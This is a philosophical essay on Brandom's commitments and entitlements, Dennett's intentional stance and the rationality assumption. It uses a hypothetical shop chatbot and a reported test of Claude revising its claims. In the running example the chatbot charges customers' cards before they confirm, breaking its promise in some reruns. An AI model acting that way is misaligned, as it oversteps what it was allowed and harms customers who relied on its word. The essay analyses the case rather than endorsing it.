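At move 2 the customer thinks "you confirmed" is false, but she still records it as a commitment, with the entitlement speakers get by default, because a score lists what the chatbot is committed to whether or not the scorekeeper agrees. Her question at move 3 removes that entitlement on her score. It also prevents the accommodation Lewis described, because she hasn't let the remark pass.

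By move 4 the chatbot is committed to the claim that it charged the card too early. It never said so, but this follows from its statements that it charged the card and that the customer has not confirmed. The manager has to record this commitment too, although he believes she did confirm. After move 5 the two scores contain the same claims. The customer and the manager still disagree about whether the chatbot kept its promise, because that depends on whether she confirmed, which each of them has to judge for themselves.

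Withdrawing "you confirmed" corrects the record of what the chatbot has claimed, but it doesn't refund the money or cancel the promise. A speaker can usually take back a claim without anyone's consent, but only the person who received a promise can release the speaker from it.

Move 4 follows MacFarlane's reading of Brandom, on which speakers who contradict themselves lose their entitlement to both claims. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, thinks Brandom can't have meant this, because Brandom recognises that a speaker with incompatible commitments may still be entitled to one of them. On Laurier's reading, the chatbot could remain entitled to "you have not confirmed" throughout if, for example, the shop's order system listed the order as unconfirmed.

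### Reliability and entitlement

Filling in the commitments in this table doesn't require knowing how often the chatbot charges early. The customer could do it on her first visit to the shop, and learning the engineer's figure of 7% wouldn't change what the chatbot is committed to. She can work out the consequences and the contradiction from the meanings of the words, and the challenge and the withdrawal are in the transcript.

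Entitlement is different, because it can depend on how reliable the speaker is. Suppose the customer had asked at move 1 why she should rely on the promise, and the shop had pointed to the chatbot's record. That record supports the promise only as evidence about this conversation, so she would be making a forecast if she accepted it.

Brandom allows a speaker to be entitled to a claim on the basis of reliability alone. His *Articulating Reasons* (2000) describes an expert on Central American pottery who can tell Toltec from Aztec fragments by looking at them but can't explain how. Colleagues who know how often she is right can still treat her verdicts as justified. The same could be true of a chatbot that kept nearly all its promises but couldn't sensibly explain why.

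How reliable a speaker is depends on which cases we count. Brandom discusses an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman in which a driver sees a real barn in an area full of fake barn fronts that look real from the road. The driver is a poor judge of barns within that area but a good one across the country. Brandom concludes that the facts don't determine which range is the right one. The same problem arises with the chatbot. Suppose, as before, that it charges early whenever a customer writes something enthusiastic and at no other time. In 100 reruns, it broke its promise to all seven enthusiastic customers and kept it with the other 93. When it makes the promise, no one knows whether the customer will write something enthusiastic, so 93% is a reasonable estimate of its reliability. Once a customer has written "Great, that's the one I want", the engineer should expect the chatbot to break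 its promise.

Assessing reliability, in turn, requires some scorekeeping. The manager counts enthusiasm as confirmation, so he concludes that the chatbot kept its promise in all 100 runs. He and the customer could agree exactly on how likely it is to charge the card after a given message and still disagree about how reliably it keeps promises. They can't settle this by checking the payment logs, because someone must first decide which messages counted as confirmation.

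Brandom's procedure doesn't include a threshold for reliability, and people set different thresholds for different purposes. A 93% record would be excellent for a weather forecast, but few customers would accept it from someone who stores their card details.

### Is a commitment an obligation?

Brandom introduces commitment and entitlement as counterparts of obligation and permission. Laurier argues that they can't be, because anyone who is obliged to do something is permitted to do it, while people are often committed to things they aren't entitled to. At move 3, for example, the chatbot is committed to "you confirmed" on the customer's score, but not entitled to it. Laurier also doubts that a commitment always comes with a reason to act on it. Someone who has said that he will kill his neighbour is committed to doing so, but it is hard to see how that gives him a reason to do it.

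According to Brandom, anyone committed to the claim that the sky is red is also committed to the claim that it isn't blue. Laurier also objects that this can't be a norm, because the second commitment comes automatically with the first and so no one could violate it. A person can, however, accept that the sky is red and irrationally refuse to accept that it isn't blue. Laurier concludes that the norms apply to acknowledging commitments, which leaves little for the commitments themselves to explain.

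MacFarlane has a similar difficulty. He knows what it means to be obliged to pay taxes, but has no idea what it would mean to be obliged to the claim that frogs are amphibians. It can't mean an obligation to assert the claim and all its consequences, since there are infinitely many. Nor can it simply mean an obligation to defend one's entitlement to the commitment, because we would first need to know what the commitment was. He suggests that commitments are more like strikes in baseball. A strike isn't an obligation, though a batter with three strikes is obliged to leave. To illustrate, he imagines scorekeepers who play Brandom's game without ever using the words "commitment" and "entitlement". They write sentences in a red column and a yellow column instead, and may punish anyone with a sentence in the red column that is missing from the yellow one.

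The objection hardly affects the chatbot's promise not to charge a card, because this is a commitment not to do something and everyone knows what would violate it. The objection has more force against claims such as "you confirmed", but the customer can keep score of these as MacFarlane suggests. An entry matters to her because of what it allows her to do, such as asking for a reason, pointing out a contradiction or no longer relying on the chatbot.

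If norms apply to acknowledging commitments, as Laurier's alternative holds, then it matters whether a chatbot can acknowledge a commitment or can only produce the sentences people use when they do.

### Scoring a language model's answers

Muhammad looked for signs of acknowledgement in a single conversation with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025. The first question was whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad read the answer as four commitments: adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies; AI companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort"; AI companions also carry real risks, such as dependency; and a ban would therefore be disproportionate, but targeted regulation would be appropriate.

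Muhammad then pressed Claude in two ways. The first was to make it reconsider its answer using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". For Brandom, a change of words can change what a speaker is committed to. Someone who says that companies exploit loneliness is committed to more than someone who says that a product has risks. Claude accepted that the new concerns were serious but kept its conclusion, arguing that governments regulate social media, gaming and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that this comparison doesn't explain why exploitation should lead to regulation rather than a ban.

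In the second test, Muhammad told Claude to take it as given that long-term studies had found AI companions to increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude replied that such evidence would "directly contradict" the benefits it had described, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harms were severe and widespread. But it never said its earlier claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a rational speaker would revise its view without clearly revising its own.

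This is weak evidence, since it comes from one conversation and one scorer, with no human answers for comparison. Claude also had good reason to hedge. The studies were invented for the test, and someone can consider what a study would show without asserting that its findings are true. A contradiction would remove Claude's entitlement to the claim about comfort only if Claude had taken on the incompatible claim itself, and it didn't clearly do that. Muhammad's question could also count as a challenge, but a speaker can answer a challenge with reasons, without declaring the claim false. A fairer test would use a real finding that the model had good reason to accept.

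Muhammad recognises that many people would have hedged in the same way, but replies that others can remind a person of what that person said, even much later, and hold that person to any revision from then on. Muhammad argues that with Claude, the reader supplies most of this continuity. Muhammad accepts that Dennett's intentional stance may work well for predicting the model, but doesn't think that settles what the model is committed to or has withdrawn.

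In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton draws a distinction that fits Muhammad's result. A system is *norm-sensitive* if it adjusts its output to norms, for instance by correcting itself when a user points out a mistake. It is *norm-responsible* if it recognises that the norms bind it and treats its statements as its own commitments. In Leighton's example, a model apologises and corrects itself when a user tells it that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, but it may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. Leighton concludes that language models are norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible. Their outputs are "commitment-apt", meaning they can function as claims in a conversation, but the commitments belong to the people who develop, deploy and use the models.

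The Canberra example depends on the assumption that both conversations have the same speaker. If each instance is a separate speaker, the second never received the correction, and we don't usually blame people for ignoring a correction given to someone else. The repeated mistake does count against the model, or against the shop's chatbot, if we treat either as one speaker across many conversations. For Leighton, memory would not be enough, because a system could retrieve an old statement without treating it as binding. The system would have to identify the statement as its own, let it constrain what it says later, and defend, revise or retract it when a conflict arises.

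Much of that list describes behaviour that engineers could build and test for. Leighton calls the missing self-awareness a conceptual gap that better training will not close, but limits the argument to current architectures, which makes it easier to defend.

Leighton also thinks that the question of whether models *really* speak has no single answer, because theories of meaning differ in what they require of a speaker. It is more useful to ask in what sense a model takes part in a conversation, and for what purpose. To buy a lamp or follow an argument, people only need to be able to use the model's sentences, challenge them and get corrections. Anyone who needs a speaker that can answer for its mistakes has to turn to the people behind the model.

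Sambrotta (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* that models only conform to patterns in how people reason, whereas following a rule requires taking part in a practice where others treat what one does as right or wrong. On this view, a chatbot's statements are "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but come from something that cannot take on the commitments.

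Sambrotta compares this proposal with three others. The first treats a chatbot's statements as proxy assertions, made on behalf of someone else. The second treats them as proto-assertions, like those of a child learning to talk. The third treats conversation with a chatbot as a game of make-believe in which the user pretends that someone is making assertions. Sambrotta rejects the second because models respond to statistics about words and not to norms of reasoning, and borrows from the third to explain why the imitation is so convincing. The objection to the first is that no identifiable person or organisation stands behind what a model says in typical conversations. The shop does stand behind its chatbot, since it put its name on it and wrote its instructions, though the objection may hold for someone chatting idly with a general-purpose assistant. Make-believe is also a poor description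 of what the customer is doing, since she relied on the promise when she handed over her real card details.

Enzo Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* argues that having commitments depends on one's position among other people. Someone who makes a commitment belongs to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction them, and they bear the consequences if they lose their entitlement. On this view, no evidence about a system's behaviour could show that it has such a position, so all tests like Muhammad's would be irrelevant. Fenoglio applies this argument to research in which models give partly accurate reports of concepts that experimenters have planted in their internal activity. These reports may show that a model can track its own states, but not that the reports count as commitments.

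A bank card's validity depends on what the bank has agreed to, so examining the plastic can't show that the card is valid. If commitments are like that, Muhammad's test couldn't have shown whether Claude has them, even if Claude had cleanly withdrawn its claim instead of hedging. Each side would have to look at how people and institutions treat the model.

Fenoglio thinks the answer is clear at present, because only people judge whether a model's output is correct, only people are accountable for acting on it, and the output has no standing in a conversation until people take it up. A more capable model would be more persuasive, but none of this would change. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system a position of its own. As a first step, a shop could keep a public register of its chatbot's promises and suspend the chatbot's access to payments after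 each breach. Customers could then challenge the chatbot and have it sanctioned, though it would still be debatable whether losing access to payments was a consequence *for the chatbot*.

### If people attribute commitments anyway

Philosophers disagree about whether users' attributions alone can give a model commitments. Brandom explains what it is to have a commitment in terms of the practice of attributing commitments, but Leighton, Sambrotta and Fenoglio require something more of the speaker.

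Suppose the customer attributes the promise to the chatbot anyway. She can then work out what else it is committed to, including things it has never mentioned. If it tries to take a deposit before she confirms, she can object that a deposit is a charge. If it contradicts itself, she can stop relying on either statement until it withdraws one. She can do all this without deciding whether it has a mind.

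She also has to keep score consistently. If the chatbot's sentences count as moves, she can't hold it to the ones that suit her and dismiss the rest as the output of a machine. When it withdraws a claim, she should stop quoting that claim against it. Her own messages count too, so once she confirms, the shop can hold her to the payment, even if she told only the chatbot.

She can attribute the promise to the chatbot without knowing how likely the chatbot is to keep it. She could check its record of keeping promises, if the shop publishes one. Without a record, she can use the chatbot's commitments to predict what it will do only by assuming that it generally keeps them. Brandom also finds this assumption in Dennett's intentional stance.

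## The assumption that links what a system ought to do with what it will do

In *True Believers*, Dennett says that the last stage of predicting a system's behavior is to work out from its beliefs and desires what it ought to do, and then predict that it will do that. Discussing Dennett in *Making It Explicit*, Brandom treats this as two steps. Someone with a good reason to act ought to act, other things being equal, but many people with a good reason to see a dentist don't go. So to predict what people will do from what they ought to do, we also have to assume that they generally do what they ought to.

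For the shop's chatbot, the whole argument runs as follows:

1. The chatbot wants to follow the shop's rules, and it believes that charging a card before the customer confirms would break them.
2. Anything with that desire and that belief ought not to charge a card before the customer confirms.
3. So the chatbot ought not to charge the card before the customer confirms.
4. The chatbot generally does what it ought to do.
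5. So the chatbot will probably not charge the card before the customer confirms.

Line 4 is the *rationality assumption*. The forecast depends on it, because lines 1 to 3 could all be true of a chatbot that charged every customer immediately. The scorekeeper instead derives line 3 from the chatbot's promise and the principle that anyone who has promised to wait ought to wait. He can stop there if he only wants to know what the chatbot is bound to do. To predict from the promise what the chatbot will do, he needs line 4 as much as the predictor does.

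The forecast failed in seven of the engineer's 100 reruns, and the predictor and the scorekeeper blame different lines. The predictor gave up line 1, deciding that the chatbot had mistaken the customer's enthusiasm for confirmation. Charging the card was sensible for a chatbot that believed this, so she kept line 4. The scorekeeper can't keep line 4 in the same way, because a misunderstanding may excuse a broken promise, but the chatbot still did something it was bound not to do. "Ought" can therefore mean either what makes sense given the chatbot's beliefs and desires or what its promise requires, and a chatbot that misreads a customer can do what makes sense and still break its promise.

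If we go by what the promise requires, line 4 is true of the 100 reruns taken together but false of the seven with enthusiastic customers, so the argument fails for those seven.

### Where the interpreter's own beliefs come from

Brandom also objects that Dennett doesn't explain why the person making the predictions has beliefs and desires. In 1971 Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only relative to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. But anyone who adopts a strategy already has beliefs and desires. If the chess computer has beliefs because its opponent can usefully treat it as having them, we still need to know why the opponent has beliefs. If the answer is that a third person can usefully treat her as a believer, the same question arises about that person.

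*Intentionality* is philosophers' term for the way beliefs and desires are about something. Brandom objects that Dennett explains only the intentionality that things get from their interpreters, and takes the interpreters' own intentionality for granted. In *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, Lauer (2009) writes that "not every understandable behaviour is understanding behaviour" and illustrates the difference with the text on a computer screen. We can judge the text correct or incorrect, but it has meaning only for us, not for the computer.

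Brandom starts instead with a community whose members hold one another to commitments. Every interpreter in it is also interpreted by others, so the account doesn't need a first interpreter outside the community. But people who attribute commitments to each other seem to need beliefs about each other, and then Brandom would face much the same problem as Dennett. The philosopher Sebastian Rödl raises a version of this objection in *Reading Brandom*, a collection of critical essays with Brandom's replies. According to Rödl, Brandom needs an idea of norms that doesn't presuppose beliefs, because he uses norms to explain what beliefs are. He also needs norms that he can't explain in non-normative terms. Rödl argues that no idea of norms can meet both requirements.

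Brandom replies that he isn't trying to reduce beliefs to anything else. Lauer explains this with a comparison to tennis. Saying exactly what counts as a proper serve or as winning a set isn't playing tennis. Similarly, Brandom tries to say what people must do to count as meaning and believing things, without claiming that his description could replace talk of meaning and belief. Lauer doesn't think Brandom succeeds where he says he does. Lauer prefers a reading on which we can't reduce the perspective of a participant, who interprets people and judges them by norms, to that of an observer, who describes them from outside, or the reverse. The customer and the engineer would then each know something about the chatbot that the other's description leaves out.

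Dennett already had part of an answer in *Real Patterns*. If a pattern in behaviour is real whether or not anyone has found it, a system can have beliefs without anyone actually interpreting it. Dennett replied to Brandom directly in *The Evolution of "Why?"* (2010). He had finally read *Making It Explicit* and agreed with it page after page. He thought Brandom's few objections to him were "in the main, right". He attributed their remaining disagreement to "a fundamental difference of direction" in their work, and hoped Brandom would accept some friendly amendments.

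Dennett starts with evolution and works towards people who give reasons. His 2014 essay, which Rouse discusses in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, begins before there was life, with repeating processes such as tides and cycles of chemical reactions. Some chemical cycles came to run inside membranes, which protected them from disruption by other processes, so they lasted and multiplied better than the rest. From then on there were reasons why the parts of such a system were arranged as they were, although nothing could yet state those reasons. On this account, organisms had reasons for what they did long before anyone could interpret them. People who can give and ask for reasons are a late result of the same process, so their beliefs don't have to come from an earlier interpreter.

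This also gives Dennett some support for the rationality assumption. Animals that regularly acted against their own interests left fewer descendants, so we can expect the survivors to do roughly what suits them. But Rouse objects that evolution doesn't settle what an animal's reasons are. A prairie dog dives into its hole when a child's kite casts a shadow nearby. The philosopher Robert Cummins says it mistakes the shadow for a predator. Another philosopher, John Haugeland, replies that we could equally well say that prairie dogs are easily spooked and haven't mistaken the shadow for anything. Natural selection favours the dive on either description. Foraging bees that have steered by the sun for days will accept a green triangle instead, though the triangle looks almost 40 times as wide as the sun. If those bees have a reason for flying in one direction, it is hard to say what the reason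 is about.

Training a language model raises the same difficulty, because it favours outputs that score well regardless of what produced them. Perhaps the shop's chatbot mistakes a customer's enthusiasm for confirmation, or perhaps it is just quick to charge cards, as the prairie dog may just be skittish. Rouse concludes that articulated reasons arose with language, and that the divide between human concepts and animal cognition is sharper than Dennett allows.

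Even if Dennett can explain where interpreters come from, a promise involves something more than biological success. A prairie dog that fails to dive may die, but it hasn't wronged anyone, whereas a chatbot that charges a customer early gives that customer grounds for complaint. Brandom thinks such norms require the difference between acknowledging a commitment oneself and attributing one to someone else. Still, in his replies in *Reading Brandom*, he grants that someone could try to explain norms through good design, as Dennett does, and he calls his own proposal experimental.

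### Four combinations of commitment and predictability

If the rationality assumption is a separate premise, it should be possible to tell what a speaker is committed to without being able to predict what it will do, and vice versa.

| | Behaviour predictable | Behaviour unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Commitments clear** | The chatbot promises not to charge until the customer confirms, and the payment software blocks every charge until she presses a button. | The chatbot makes the same promise and charges early in half of all conversations, with no pattern that anyone can find. |
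| **No commitments** | A thermostat turns on the heating whenever the room drops below 65 degrees. | A program prints letters chosen at random. |

In the top-right case, the customer knows what the chatbot is obliged to do, but nobody can predict what it will do more accurately than by tossing a coin. She can still complain about every early charge, just as she could if early charges were rare.

The thermostat example comes from Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Under the intentional stance, we would say that the thermostat perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65 and thought that closing the switch would raise it. Saying this adds nothing for anyone who knows about the switch. Bennett thinks the stance is worthwhile when it lets us make predictions we couldn't make otherwise, such as that an animal will go after a rabbit *somehow*. A chatbot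 can be predictable in the same way as the animal and still belong in the bottom left. Suppose it always finds the cheapest way to deliver a parcel, whatever routes the couriers offer that day, and never mentions cost to anyone. We could predict it well by attributing a desire to save customers money. If it chose an expensive courier one day, we would be surprised, but the customer couldn't say it had gone back on its word.

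The chatbot that charges early in 93 runs out of 100 belongs in the top left, with the one whose software blocks early charges. Its promise is clear, and it is also clear that the chatbot will probably break it. A predictor could reach that conclusion by counting early charges or by attributing to the chatbot a desire to take payment quickly. If she reasoned from the promise through line 4, she would wrongly predict that the chatbot will keep it.

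These cases show that neither kind of attribution guarantees the other for a particular system, but this independence is limited. Any one banknote may be a forgery, but they couldn't all be forgeries, because there would be nothing to imitate. Similarly, a speaker might break any given promise, but nothing could count as a promise if speakers never did anything they had committed themselves to. A predictor who never mentions promises might also rely on norms when she decides what a chatbot believes.

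### Whether attributing beliefs requires norms

The computer scientist Bryan Wilder argues that it does, because we can make sense of any behaviour whatever by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires. It is easy to show this. List every situation *s* that the chatbot has been in, and write *c(s)* for what it did there. Now say that in situation *s* it valued each possible action *a* at

u(a, s) = 1 if a = c(s), and 0 otherwise.

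Under this formula, the chatbot always did what it most wanted, whether it charged early always, never or at random. But the formula can't predict what the chatbot will do with the next customer, because the list has no entry for her.

The predictor might try to avoid such attributions by preferring simple ones. That rules out the long list, but it doesn't tell her what the chatbot wants. Suppose someone says that the chatbot wants to break the shop's rules and reliably does the opposite of what it wants. This is hardly more complicated than saying that it wants to follow the rules and does so, and the two accounts fit the transcripts equally well. If she only cares about the next charge, she needn't choose, since both lead to the same forecast. But to say what the chatbot *wants*, she has to reject the first account, and her reason is that agents ought to pursue what they want.

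Wilder places systems on a spectrum. An agent at one end is so disordered that its response to one situation is no guide to its response to another, and it has no beliefs. An agent at the other end forms its beliefs perfectly from the evidence and always picks the action with the best expected result. A system is near that end only if we can predict it from beliefs and desires related as they are in a rational agent, so predictability alone isn't enough. Savage's theorem, a classic result in decision theory, makes this exact. If an agent's preferences among uncertain options are coherent enough, it acts as though it assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and maximises its expected utility. We can call those probabilities its beliefs.

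Wilder and a doctoral student, Khurram Yamin, have applied a related standard to language models in simple decision tasks. An agent's belief should sum up everything it knows about the unknown facts. Once we know the belief, the facts themselves should therefore tell us nothing more about what the agent will do:

P(action | belief, facts) = P(action | belief).

Suppose we say that the chatbot is 80% sure that a customer has confirmed. Then, among all the customers we say this about, it should charge those who really confirmed no more often than those who didn't. If it does charge them more often, it is acting on information that the 80% leaves out, so either we have the wrong number or the chatbot has no such belief. Wilder reports that strong models come close to meeting conditions like this one but don't fully meet them.

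The rationality assumption also helps the predictor learn from her failures. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that the chatbot understands confirmation as its customers do, and gives 10% to the idea that it counts enthusiasm. She assumes that it does what makes sense, given its beliefs and its desire to follow the rules, 95% of the time. It should then charge an enthusiastic customer early in 5% of cases if it understands confirmation correctly, and in 95% if it counts enthusiasm. When it charges one early, the probability that it counts enthusiasm rises from 10% to

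(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 68%.

After a second early charge, it is about 98%. Now suppose she assumes only that the chatbot does what makes sense half the time. Both ideas would then give an early charge a probability of 50%, and the 10% would not change however many transcripts she read.

So the predictor needs a standard of rationality to find out what the chatbot believes, but it is less clear that this makes her attributions normative in Brandom's sense. Brandom's *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality* divides theories of meaning into those that explain how people *ought* to use words and rivals such as behaviourism. Wilder's standard could fit either kind. Physicists predict how far a block will slide by starting with a frictionless surface and then correcting for friction, without implying that the block ought to have kept going. A predictor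 could treat the perfectly rational agent as the same kind of idealisation. She would rewrite line 2 as a claim about what an ideal agent *would* do, and line 4 as the claim that the chatbot is close to ideal.

Fodor and Lepore oppose the normative view. They point out that the consensus Dennett sketched in 1987 doesn't explain why talk of beliefs should be indispensable if it refers to nothing. The obvious explanation, which Fodor defended for decades, is that beliefs exist and cause behaviour. If so, we can get from line 1 to line 5 without mentioning what anyone ought to do. A causal generalisation about how beliefs and desires produce actions would be enough, and psychologists would have the job of finding it.

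Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, argues that psychologists attribute beliefs and desires all the time to explain behaviour that isn't rational. A gambler who has watched a roulette wheel land on red five times may bet on black because he believes that black is due. We can explain his bet and predict the next one by attributing to him a belief he ought not to have. Rey also doubts that there is any single account of what rationality requires, and notes that parts of the mind work in isolation from what a person knows. Someone who has measured two lines and found them equal may still see one as longer. A predictor who assumed that the mind follows the norms of reasoning would wrongly expect the measurement to change how the lines look.

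These examples show that we don't need to assume someone is rational at every point, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that we need to assume he is mostly rational. The gambler wants to win, believes that he will win by betting on the right colour and puts his chips where he means to. We can identify his one bad belief because so much else about him makes sense. Replacing line 2 with a causal generalisation is also difficult in practice, because nobody has observed what a chatbot does when it believes that a customer is paying with her late husband's gift card and it wants to spare her feelings. We can still make a reasonable guess by working out what would be sensible. Psychologists' findings about common errors improve such guesses but don't replace them.

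Papineau (1999) argues that the norms of judgement pose no special problem for describing people in scientific terms, though many philosophers, including Brandom, think they do. He agrees that people ought to believe what is true, but he thinks this is because truth is worth having for moral or personal reasons, and those values raise no difficulty peculiar to belief. On this view, someone could describe the chatbot's beliefs completely before asking whether they are the ones it ought to have.

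Normativists have an older argument that Papineau's proposal doesn't obviously answer. It comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and Reinikainen (2024), in *Making Meaning*, considers it the central problem about how words get their meanings. A person has only ever added finitely many numbers. Everything she has done and is disposed to do fits the rule for addition, but it also fits a rule that agrees with addition up to some enormous number and gives different answers after that. The problem is to explain what makes it true that she meant addition. Similarly, if no customer has ever paid by gift card, the transcripts fit both the ordinary meaning of the chatbot's word "confirm" and a deviant one that differs only for gift cards. Since past behaviour doesn't settle which meaning the word has, normativists conclude that meaning must depend on how the word ought to be used.

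Reinikainen began his dissertation to defend Brandom and ended up rejecting this part of his philosophy. He accepts that Brandom's norms would in principle solve Kripke's problem. But if someone asks what justifies the norms, the answers must return to something already assumed, stop at something unjustified or continue for ever, and Reinikainen doesn't think Brandom avoids all three. The dispute remains open, but it makes little practical difference to the engineer, who needs a standard of rationality whether it is a norm that binds the chatbot or an idealisation that describes it.

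### How much failure a commitment can survive

The philosopher Bruno Mölder goes furthest in separating interpretation from actual behaviour. Beisecker (2017), in *Whither Normativity?*, explains Mölder's view that to believe something is to meet the proper standards for having that belief attributed to you. Mölder thinks this improves on Dennett and Davidson because it doesn't require people to behave mostly rationally. People can be interpretable and still fall short of the norms their interpreters rightly hold them to. Mölder therefore keeps line 3 of the chatbot argument but doesn't need line 4.

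Beisecker is sympathetic and suggests how this could work. Beisecker thinks "people who want something try to get it" functions more like a rule that we teach to children and enforce on adults than like a generalisation confirmed by observation, which is how we tend to hear it. This would also explain why most people end up predictable. Someone who breaks the rule either hasn't learned it yet or is flouting it, and we respond differently in the two cases. Beisecker adds that we often attribute beliefs for reasons other than prediction, such as to learn from other people or to decide whether they deserve praise or blame, and that we often wonder most about what they think when they have just done something unexpected.

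A system could fail to meet every one of its commitments and still have them. Suppose a man borrows money from his friends every month, promises to repay it by Friday and never does. He loses the entitlement because of his record, but he has still made a promise each time. Now suppose the program printing random letters happens to produce the sentence "I will not charge your card until you confirm." It has promised nothing, yet its record will be perfect, because it has no access to anyone's card and so will never charge one early. The difference between the man and the program therefore can't be how often their actions match their words.

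The two cases differ in what surrounds the sentence. The borrower knows when Friday is. He avoids his friends on Saturday, has an excuse ready when they catch him, and is indignant when someone fails to repay him. All of this makes sense if he promised to repay the money, and very little of it does otherwise. The program's next line of text is equally likely to be any string of letters of a given length, and nothing in it relates to cards or confirmation.

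Davidson's principle of charity explains why this matters. His interpreter could treat Kurt's "Es regnet" under a clear sky as a mistake only because Kurt mostly said it when it was raining. In the same way, we can say the borrower broke a promise to repay money only if we know that he means repayment by "repay", and we learn that from the many occasions when he uses the word as other people do. If he used all his words at random, we would have no more reason to call the sentence a promise than a greeting. Similarly, when the predictor assumed in her calculation that the chatbot did what made sense half the time, she learned nothing about its beliefs from the transcripts.

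This gives a reason to think that a speaker must do what it ought to do at least some of the time, but that minimum applies to its conduct as a whole. A speaker can fail to repay every loan and still be committed to repaying them, but if it failed at everything, we couldn't say what it had failed to do. So we should look at more than the charges when we judge the chatbot that charges early in 93 runs out of 100. If it agrees that a deposit would count as a charge, admits that it should have waited when a customer complains, and tries to refund her, it is breaking promises. If it denies that any money has moved, then thanks her for confirming something else, then offers to wait until Friday to charge a card it has already charged, we have less and less reason to say that it ever promised anything in particular.

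A sentence can have a clear meaning without committing whoever produced it. The customer knows what "I will not charge your card" means, but the random program printed the same words without promising anything, and so does an actor who says them on stage. The meaning of the English words is therefore not enough for her to hold the chatbot to them. The scorekeeper also depends on some regularities in the chatbot's behavior. He doesn't have to know whether it will keep this promise, but he needs it to use words and respond to challenges in a way he can follow.

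We can't say exactly how much regularity is enough. Charity requires a speaker to be right and consistent for the most part, but nobody has a way of counting beliefs or moves that would turn "for the most part" into a percentage. A strict standard would exclude people, if Rey is right about how often they reason badly. The threshold may also depend on who is interpreting the conversation. A patient customer may find a promise in a garbled conversation that the engineer considers meaningless, and Brandom allows their scores to differ.

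It is also unclear how much of the speaker's history to consider. A chatbot might be coherent when it makes a promise and lapse into nonsense 200 messages later. If a man promised to repay a loan and then had a stroke, we would still say he had promised, which suggests that only coherence at the time of the promise matters. But Beisecker thinks that we generally hold back from attributing a mind in the full sense to systems that never adjust after repeated failures, and we can only see whether a system adjusts by observing it over time. The chatbot may correct itself within a conversation as soon as the customer objects, yet make the same mistake with every enthusiastic customer over a year, unless someone at the shop changes its instructions.

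## Whether being held to account makes a system more predictable

People who adjust after repeated failures usually do so because others complain, ask for reasons or stop relying on them. The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think this pressure explains much of why people are predictable. If they are right, the rationality assumption is largely true of people because people pressure one another to be rational, and the scorekeeper produces regularities that the predictor relies on. Holding the shop's chatbot to its word may or may not have the same effect.

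### How people make each other predictable

Philosophers call our everyday way of explaining actions by beliefs and desires *folk psychology*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) also calls it the intentional stance. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, argues that people attribute beliefs mainly to regulate one another. The usual view is that they do it to find out what is already in someone's mind and to predict what that person will do.

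She models this on chess. Beginners learn to shape their play to the rules, with a lot of correction from other players. As they improve, they also get better at seeing what their opponents are trying to do, but only as long as those opponents play by the same rules. If an opponent moves a rook diagonally, a player tells him that rooks don't move like that, rather than trying to work out which unknown rules he is following.

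McGeer thinks we treat beliefs the same way. We expect people to believe what their evidence supports and to act on what they believe, and we challenge them when they don't. She agrees with Dennett that any animal that survives must roughly conform to such norms, but an animal does so without being aware of them. People can state the norms, argue about them and adjust. This would explain why we predict a colleague better than a squirrel, even though the colleague's behaviour is far more complicated, and why we do worse with people from an unfamiliar culture. McGeer accepts that language explains part of the difference, since a colleague can tell us what she is thinking.

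Zawidzki calls the process *mindshaping*, in contrast to *mindreading*. In *The Complementarity of Mindshaping and Mindreading*, Peters sets out the arguments that Zawidzki and McGeer share. One is that the same behaviour can have too many explanations. Someone who raises a hand may want to greet a friend, hail a taxi or call a waiter, and an observer with nothing else to go on could never consider every possibility in time. Shared norms reduce the possibilities to a few. Another is that attributing a mental state to someone can lead them to have it. A cabinetmaker who wrongly believes that his son wants to follow him into the trade gives the boy tools and praises his efforts, and the boy comes to want it.

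Another argument is that when someone contradicts a belief we attributed to her, we often criticise her instead of revising the attribution. If McGeer and Zawidzki are right, everyday attributions of belief work like the scorekeeper's records of commitments, and the predictor's use of them is unusual.

*Justification, conversation, and folk psychology* (Fernández Castro 2019) defends the related view that we mention beliefs mainly to justify or condemn behaviour that breaks a norm. "Sara ran away because the building was on fire" commits the speaker to the claim that there was a fire. Saying that she ran away "because she thought the building was on fire" excuses her without that commitment. Uku Tooming had objected that people could excuse one another without any concept of belief, for instance by saying that someone broke the eggs to make an omelette. Fernández Castro replies that such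 people could excuse Sara this way only if they shared her view about the fire.

As evidence, Fernández Castro cites experiments in which people gave reasons and states of mind more often when explaining puzzling actions than when explaining ordinary ones. But people who attribute beliefs to predict actions would also do this, because puzzling actions are the ones they failed to foresee. In the shop's case, the manager offers the customer an excuse when he says "It thought you had confirmed", and the engineer can use the same sentence to forecast more early charges.

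*Making Folk Psychology Explicit* connects these views with Brandom's by using scorekeeping to describe how people explain actions by citing reasons. Zawidzki also makes this connection, holding that attributing a belief in the full sense involves attributing commitments. On this account, the customer who records "you confirmed" on the chatbot's score is already doing folk psychology.

Peters accepts that attributions shape people but denies that shaping comes first. In a 1975 experiment, some children repeatedly heard that they should be tidy, while others heard that they *were* tidy. The first group littered slightly less for a time, then returned to the control group's level. The second group's littering fell sharply and stayed low. Peters argues that a description has more force than a demand if the speaker believes it and the child can tell that the speaker does. Both conditions require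 mindreading. The littering rates fit this explanation but don't establish it, since the children may simply have come to think of themselves as tidy. Classroom studies support Peters more directly, because they found that teachers' expectations affected pupils most when the teachers were certain of them.

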